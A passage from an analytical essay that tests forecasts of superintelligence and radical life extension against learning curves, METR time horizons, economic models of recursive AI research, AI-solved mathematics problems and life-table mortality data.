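The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in estimating the drift. A short record gives only a rough estimate, and the resulting error grows with every year of the forecast.

To test this they used hindcasting, which means pretending to stand at some date in the past and forecasting years whose outcome is now known. With only six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a forecaster who has seen only a few years can easily mistake a run for the trend. Farmer and Lafond correct for this with a parameter θ, which changes the variance to

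K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well. At the longest horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the forecasts.

Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and ten yearly changes on record. The drift and K are roughly those of solar panels, but the history is shorter. The central forecast for 20 years ahead is e^(−2), or 13.5% of today's cost. On the simple formula the variance is 0.0225 × 60 = 1.35, so one standard deviation is 1.16, and the range within one standard deviation of the forecast is about 4% to 43% of today's cost. With the correction, the range widens to about 3% to 64%, and the technology has roughly a one in ten chance of costing more in 20 years than it does now. Two-thirds of the variance in the simple version comes from uncertainty about the drift. A single-number forecast that extends ten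 years of data by 20 years leaves out this wide range of possible costs.

Even these ranges are too narrow for a technology that has not begun to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost. One was nuclear electricity, which had been getting more expensive. Dropping them was reasonable for their purpose, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether its cost will fall.

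### Borrowing the curve of another field

Kurzweil borrows the pace of computing for medicine, and Farmer and Lafond's data show how much depends on which technology a forecaster borrows from.

| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years |
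| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | never, on this trend |

The five fastest-improving of the 53 technologies were DNA sequencing and four kinds of electronic hardware. Almost all the others improved by about 10% a year or less, and the median was around 7%. So a forecaster who assumes an unmeasured technology will improve as fast as transistors has picked one of the most extreme cases and needs a reason.

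DNA sequencing is the best evidence that biology can move at that speed. At the average rate in the table, the price of reading a human genome fell about 24,000-fold between 2001 and 2013. Over the same years, life expectancy in the United States rose by about two years. Cheaper sequencing has helped, especially in diagnosing rare diseases and choosing cancer drugs. But developing a treatment also requires working out which genetic differences matter, finding a drug that acts on them, and showing that patients live longer. If sequencing makes up 10% of the total cost of developing a treatment, making it free reduces that cost by only 10%.

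The cost of genome sequencing also stopped falling at its earlier pace. A genome cost about $5,000 in 2013. At the average rate of decline up to then, it would have cost less than $5 by 2022, but the actual price that year was about $500. The projection was off by more than a factor of 100, but this is only a little over one standard deviation under Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, because sequencing prices had been so erratic. They found that technologies that improve faster are generally less predictable.

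Ageing itself has no learning curve to extend. The natural measure would be the cost of adding a year of life by slowing ageing, but nobody has yet shown that any treatment does this in people. Life expectancy data exist, but they reflect everything from road safety to smoking as well as medicine. Some companies sell tests of "biological age" based on blood or DNA, but different tests can give the same person quite different ages, so they don't provide an agreed unit. Enthusiasts instead plot the price of the inputs.

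### From a cheaper input to a new ability

A falling cost makes something newly possible only if it crosses some threshold, so a forecaster has to know where the threshold is. In one example where this works, Farmer and Lafond imagine a source of power that costs a third as much as solar panels did in 2013 and never gets cheaper. With the price of solar falling by about 10% a year, solar is most likely to match that source after 11 years. They can calculate this because both prices are in dollars.

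Longevity escape velocity has an exact threshold, but no learning curve leads to it. AI has several well-measured learning curves, but nobody knows what value on any of them would amount to superintelligence.

One of the curves tracks the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that this was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Another tracks the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, which Epoch AI says has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. With a range that wide, a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing the milestone. Both curves measure inputs, as the price of sequencing does, although computing power is a much larger part of building an AI system than sequencing is of curing a disease.

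### A population curve that went to infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population can master its environment better and grow faster still. Their formula makes population almost inversely proportional to the time left before a certain date:

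population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The formula's typical error was only 7% across nearly two thousand years. Its best fit gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen, so scoring it as a sincere forecast would be unfair. It is still a very good example of a curve that fits the past and fails afterwards. The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates.

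| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the final date. Anyone checking the forecast against population counts would have grown steadily more impressed with it.

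The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate about twenty years before it was visible in the headcount. For the formula to hold, annual population growth had to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to nearly 4% in 2000. Growth actually peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, so the mechanism had visibly failed by the 1970s. For any claim of accelerating progress, including the singularity hypothesis, it is useful to check whether the growth rate is rising, because the level can still seem to fit the claim for decades after the rate stops rising.

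A later analysis, *End of the world in 2026?*, attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Resource limits are the usual reason to expect a curve to flatten, but I don't think they explain what happened, because food did not run out. People in both rich and poor countries chose to have smaller families. So a curve can flatten for a reason that neither its supporters nor its critics were considering.

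All exponentials end, but it is very hard to predict when. The standard model of saturation is the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tiny differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of that ceiling.

Arithmetic can sometimes give a rough idea of when growth must slow. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres could already draw about 30 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly as much as New York State at its peak. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years and chips became twice as energy-efficient every two years, AI would need some 9,000 gigawatts, more than twice the world's current average electricity generation. Growth will almost certainly slow before then. Four years of the same growth would require about 300 gigawatts, which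 would be extremely hard to build but is not absurd. Saturation is therefore a strong objection to extending the computing curve to 2040, but a fairly weak one to the forecasts for 2027 or 2028.

Growth in new computing power has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

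### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's "time horizon" comes closer to measuring ability. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty, so an AI system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would.

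Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that the doubling time measured from 2019 is 196.5 days. Measured from 2023, it is 130.8 days. This curve does well on the test that von Foerster's formula failed, because its growth rate has gone up.

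The individual measurements are less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. Fast growth reduces the effect of this uncertainty on forecast dates. At a doubling every 130.8 days, a starting point of 12 hours in February 2026 would lead to a month of full-time human work in June 2027. Starting from 5 hours moves the date to November 2027, and starting from 66 hours moves it to July 2026. If the growth rate is right, the thirteenfold range in starting points therefore produces a sixteen-month range of dates.

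A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that the doubling time is mostly robust to errors in the human task times. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though some of these times come from a few attempts or from guesswork. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong too.

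METR's task set has also been saturating, and it became unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) explained in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

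The learning curve for AI comes from work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, because companies can train a model intensively on it. Forecasting superintelligence requires extending that curve to work that is slow or difficult to check.

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the curve does not hold even for AI companies' own research. He finds that AI agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

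He is right about the gap, which is enormous. I'm less convinced that real-world progress is slow, because the company's own figures suggest otherwise at lower levels of reliability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. In October, their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower when tasks were twice as long, which suggests it would have been about 23% on tasks of around 8 to 16 hours. At that success rate, task length doubled about twice in seven months, close to the benchmark's pace. This comparison is rough because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

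If real work and the benchmark improve at the same pace, a 33-fold gap puts real work just under two years behind. If progress at 80% reliability is as slow as Naam believes, the delay is longer, and that delay matters most for jobs where one failure in five is too many. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

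### When a new technology takes over

Defenders of radical forecasts can reasonably reply to the argument from saturation that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over and the larger trend continues. Kurzweil has long made this case about computing, which went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. The evidence on computing supports him. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods, and conclude that Moore's law may be only an approximation that works for 50 years or less. Someone who predicted in 1950 that computing would stall when vacuum tubes reached their limits would have been wrong, because transistors replaced them.

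But a successor technology doesn't always arrive. Allowing for inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, despite a century of better mining equipment. Farmer and Lafond mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by a factor of ten over a century. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Supersonic jets were a successor that worked, but airlines gave them up. We remember the cases in computing where a successor did arrive, and a chart that includes only the successful technologies, chosen in hindsight, will always look smooth.

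Von Foerster and his colleagues relied on a similar reply, arguing that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves and would keep doing so for at least three more generations. So far they have been right about the technology, but population still stopped following the curve.

A fairer test is whether the successor already exists and has its own curve. AI has passed this test at least once, with "reasoning models", which companies train by rewarding correct answers to problems. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024. Task lengths grew faster when these models appeared, even as the growth of new computing power slowed. Early in 2026 a LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November results show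 no clear sign of this slowdown yet on tasks a computer can check. If it comes in 2027, the forecasts will depend on another successor, which their defenders should be able to identify.

Medicine has also advanced through a succession of methods. Clean water and vaccines saved mostly children, and later drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol saved mostly older adults. Together they kept life expectancy rising at a fairly steady pace, without the acceleration that escape velocity needs. The proposed next step is to treat ageing itself, by methods such as clearing out worn-out cells or resetting cells to a younger state. These methods may work, but none yet has even two measurements of years added to human life, the minimum needed to plot a trend.

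## Will AI progress feed on itself, or do ideas get harder to find?

A learning curve shows how fast people have improved a technology, so it could be a poor guide to AI if AI takes over the research. Each advance would then strengthen the workforce that makes the next one, which is the core idea of the singularity hypothesis. The main objection is that each advance also makes the next one harder to find. Economists have tried to estimate the relative strength of these two effects, and most of their estimates are not far from the point where they balance.

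### From a better machine to an explosion

I. J. Good's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The last step doesn't follow, because "better" could mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, its successor adds 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would stay below 22%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Good's argument. An explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if one slow part of research holds up the rest.

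The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in 2010 with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though he thought the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. The first reply is enough to defeat the argument, because the thesis has to hold over many generations of machines.

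Nick Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is more precise. He divides the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

If effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. Bostrom gets something much faster by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His model's 18-month path to infinity follows if people keep contributing a fixed effort and the machine adds an effort that starts out equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence, I:

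dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

Here I starts at 1, and k is set so that people working alone would double I every 18 months. With the machine's help, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that people who use equations predicting infinite intelligence by a certain date expect the equations to stop matching reality before then. He also shows that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. For example, if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A is still finite after any length of time. So evidence that AI progress is accelerating is not yet evidence of a singularity in Bostrom's sense.

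Bostrom based his assumption about recalcitrance on Moore's law. He supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improving them had become easier in proportion to their power. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that chip makers kept the law going between 1971 and 2014 by increasing their research about eighteenfold. The productivity of that research fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

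### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad uses that finding as part of a broader case against the singularity hypothesis, which begins with the burden of proof. Defenders of the hypothesis typically expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and Chalmers considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad thinks such a claim deserves a low probability until there is strong evidence for it. If he is right, this gives us a low starting probability, but it isn't evidence against an explosion. It also applies with less force to more modest claims, such as several years of AI progress happening in a few months. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the summary of his 2022 working paper, but softened this to "undersupported" in the published version.

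His second objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and gives agriculture and computer chips as examples. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain, whoever is looking for them. If so, a fixed amount of research will produce slower and slower progress. This doesn't settle what happens when progress itself increases the amount of research, which is the case the singularity hypothesis describes.

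Bottlenecks are the third problem. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up at all, so the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The slow part limits any acceleration for as long as it stays the same size. The limit in this example is still very high, though, since AI research running ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

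Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom when Thorstad wrote, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must therefore end, but it could end before or after AI reaches superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence on very little power.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. This would mean that exponential growth in intelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

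Later evidence has weakened this objection more than the others. Part of it depends on the choice of units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of performance that grew exponentially, and said nobody had offered a plausible one. METR published its time horizons ten months after his article came out, and they have kept doubling. He can still reply, correctly, that a system that completes tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as intelligent, but the dispute is then about what intelligence means rather than how long the tasks are.

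### When research pays for more research

Economists have a simple way to weigh harder ideas against a growing research force. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

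growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times the software doubles in quality each time total research to date doubles.

The table compares three cases. Each starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent software progress. In the accelerating case, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, their averages from studies of three areas of AI. In the slowing case, λ is 1 and β is 1.2.

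| | Accelerating (r = 1.39) | Steady (r = 1) | Slowing (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |

After the ninth doubling, progress in the accelerating case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The exact timing is sensitive to λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most economists keep λ at 1 or below because they assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

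The model also changes what Bloom and colleagues' finding means. From 1971 to 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That puts r at around 5, far above the threshold, so even an eighteenfold fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion. There was no explosion in chips because better chips didn't do the research. The estimate of r is also generous, since the effort includes spending on equipment as well as people. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but whether that prevents an explosion depends on how much harder they get.

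For AI software, the answer is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Tadepalli's own estimate alongside those of four other teams. Eth and Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4. The table shows Tadepalli's estimate and those of the other three teams: Erdil and colleagues (led by Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo), Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

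| Area | Estimate of r | Range | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more on large computers than on small ones. Researchers may therefore be crediting new ideas with gains that needed bigger machines, and those gains wouldn't continue if the stock of computers were fixed. On the other hand,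 Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and these have been large. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called the evidence from Erdil's team inconclusive, and nothing since has settled the question.

### The slow parts of research

The simple model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore has two conditions for an explosion. AI has to get cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink, each fast enough relative to the growth in research effort. People become the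 bottleneck if AI only gets cheaper, and the same computers have to cover more and more work if it only learns new tasks.

This partly answers Thorstad's bottleneck objection. He assumed that a fast explosion requires overcoming every major bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough. In his baseline estimate, it shrinks about 3.5 times as fast as necessary. Cost is the tighter constraint. AI has been getting about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year for the same quality of work, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so the return is barely above break-even. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

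His estimate for the share of human work is uncertain because it relies on METR's tasks, which are mostly ones whose results a computer can check. From these, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If the work left to people is mainly judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, longer time horizons may reduce it much more slowly.

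Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied its role in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline estimate, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so a huge AI workforce could make do with few computers. But if the experiments that matter have to be as large as the newest models, a million extra researchers would be waiting for the same machines. Whether an explosion happens could therefore depend on how often results from small experiments hold for large models, which nobody outside the companies knows.

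The time needed to produce each new generation of AI also limits growth. Ord shows that growth can't run to infinity unless that time shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten this, or keep improving one model without starting again, but some delay will remain. A minimum generation time rules out Bostrom's 18-month curve, at least near its end, but still allows very fast growth. If every generation took three months and were ten times better than the last, AI would improve ten-thousandfold in a year.

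### How much AI research does AI already do?

When Thorstad's working paper appeared in 2022, AI did almost none of the work of building AI, but that is no longer true. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems have also outperformed human experts on a problem in AI safety research and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 still can't solve some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

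AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by as much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the remaining 74%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. This larger gain is plausible because AI also helps with the work that people supervise closely. For progress to keep accelerating after a one-time doubling, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

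Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this directly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came into use is 9%, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they found that the figure has been rising. The 9% is based on how much faster engineers say AI makes them, which is weak evidence because people often misjudge their own speed.

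The research workforce could still grow suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does today, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million such researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Even with r below 1, a jump of that size could cause a burst of progress before the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it down.

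### What the solved maths problems show

Mathematics is the clearest example of what happens when AI is used heavily in a research field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and summaries of papers. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. From 1975 to 2025, a problem in the top 300 had about a 1% chance of being solved each year. Since May 2026, the annual rate has been around 60%.

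Binder's figures mostly count against the suspicion that AI was just solving problems that happened to be easy for machines. AI solved five of the ten most-discussed problems, and explicit counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, made up only a fifth of its results in the top 300, compared with a quarter for people over the last decade. It seems that a field can advance at a steady pace for fifty years, with good ideas apparently scarce, and then speed up about fiftyfold when a new kind of researcher arrives. Thorstad's claim that difficulty lies entirely in the problem and not in the researcher therefore looks too strong.

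But there are signs that the remaining problems in mathematics are harder, too. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of them, and that 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of the full list. Binder estimates that nine typical solutions cost an average of $110 each in computing, whereas the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow cost $2.7 million, about 25,000 times as much. The same model would probably find less on a second pass through the list. The next wave of solutions depends on a better model, and so on how quickly AI research can produce one.

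So far, the new mathematics has done little to help with that. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, although he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. The most promising candidate is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying them takes up most of the computing in AI. According to a comment quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The proofs therefore show that AI can do a great deal of research, but they do not show that this research makes AI better.

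Checking an answer also takes little effort in mathematics, an advantage most sciences lack. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of computer code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In comments included in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says he thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

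Physics and biology depend on experiments, and faster theorizing doesn't make experiments run faster. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes this case and mentions an OpenAI researcher who spent 400 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) without getting a realistic theory of quantum gravity. One failure is weak evidence, especially on a problem that physicists have also failed to solve for decades. But the general point is sound, because a biologist with a thousand good hypotheses about ageing still has to test them on cells, animals and finally people.

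AI research falls between the two. Researchers can quickly find out whether a new piece of code runs faster, and perhaps in days whether a change helps a small model train better. Finding out whether the same change works in the largest models can take months and a large part of a company's computers. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for the quick tests, and these are a big part of the work. For the slow ones, AI research looks more like biology, and Thorstad's bottleneck objection is as strong as when he made it.

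### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if all five of Thorstad's objections are correct, they don't show that superintelligence won't arrive. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that it will then quickly and greatly surpass it. In the slowing case in the table, software still improves 512-fold in a little over six years with no new computers, and companies are in fact adding computers and staff as fast as they can. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, all the progress of the last few years, including the mathematics, happened without an intelligence explosion.

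An explosion could also happen without superintelligence. Ord notes that many of the economic models describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which would produce an enormous number of researchers no cleverer than the ones before. He calls this a labour explosion. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could improve very rapidly at the narrow skills useful for AI research while its broader abilities grow much more slowly. Such a system might double its own efficiency every month and still be bad at running a company or planning a clinical trial.

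The threshold therefore affects the date of superintelligence much more than its possibility. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 depends on AI research speeding up considerably, or at least on the present pace continuing without a bottleneck. A forecast for 2040, like Erdil's median for full automation, could be right even if r is well below 1. The threshold also affects how much warning people would get, since the same nine doublings take 17 months in one case and more than six years in another.

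Better data could narrow the range considerably. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his two conditions hold, more than all his other inputs combined. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish this rate, along with how they divide research spending between people and computers and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies are in the best position to measure all three, but they have published only partial data.

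## Do mortality data rule out radical life extension?

AI companies publish only some of the figures needed to test forecasts about AI, but governments record nearly every death. Demographers use these records to measure how much death rates have fallen at every age, and they find that gains in life expectancy have slowed in the countries where people live longest. This slowdown is strong evidence against forecasts that simply extend past gains, but much weaker evidence about treatments that don't exist yet.

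### How life expectancy is calculated

The usual figure is period life expectancy, the average length of life if people faced one year's death rates throughout their lives. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies the American death rates of 2023 to 100,000 imaginary newborn boys. In their first year 0.6% die, leaving 99,399. The table then applies the death rate for one-year-olds to the survivors, and so on until nobody is left. Dividing the total years they live by 100,000 gives a life expectancy of 75.79 years. The figure for girls is 81.06. These figures summarize mortality in 2023 and don't forecast how long children born that year will live, because death rates will have changed by the time they are old.

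Saving a child raises life expectancy far more than saving an old person. On the 2023 table, a boy saved at birth gains about 75 years, while a man saved at 80 gains 8.5. If 15% of babies die in their first year and the rest live to 60 on average, ending those infant deaths would raise life expectancy by nine years. In the United States today, so few babies die that ending infant deaths would add less than six months.

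American life expectancy rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a review of research on ageing and illness. Over the same period, life expectancy at 65 rose by only about seven years. Based on the 2023 life table, if no American died before 65, life expectancy would be 83.1 years for men and 85.7 for women. Any further increase would require people over 65 to live longer.

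### The slowdown since 1990

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted that life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85. He and three colleagues returned to the question in a 2024 *Nature Aging* paper, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed in almost all of them.

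Outside the United States, life expectancy rose by about 6.5 years on average, or 0.22 years per calendar year. The 6.5-year figure also appears in SciTechDaily's *New Research Suggests That We Are Nearing the Limit of Human Life*. The paper uses "radical life extension" for a gain of 0.3 years per year, which is roughly the 20th-century pace and much less than the term usually implies. Only South Korea and, during the 1990s, Hong Kong reached that pace. By the 2010s, eight of the ten populations were gaining less than 0.2 years per year, according to the medical newsletter Peter Attia MD, and life expectancy in the United States had almost stopped rising.

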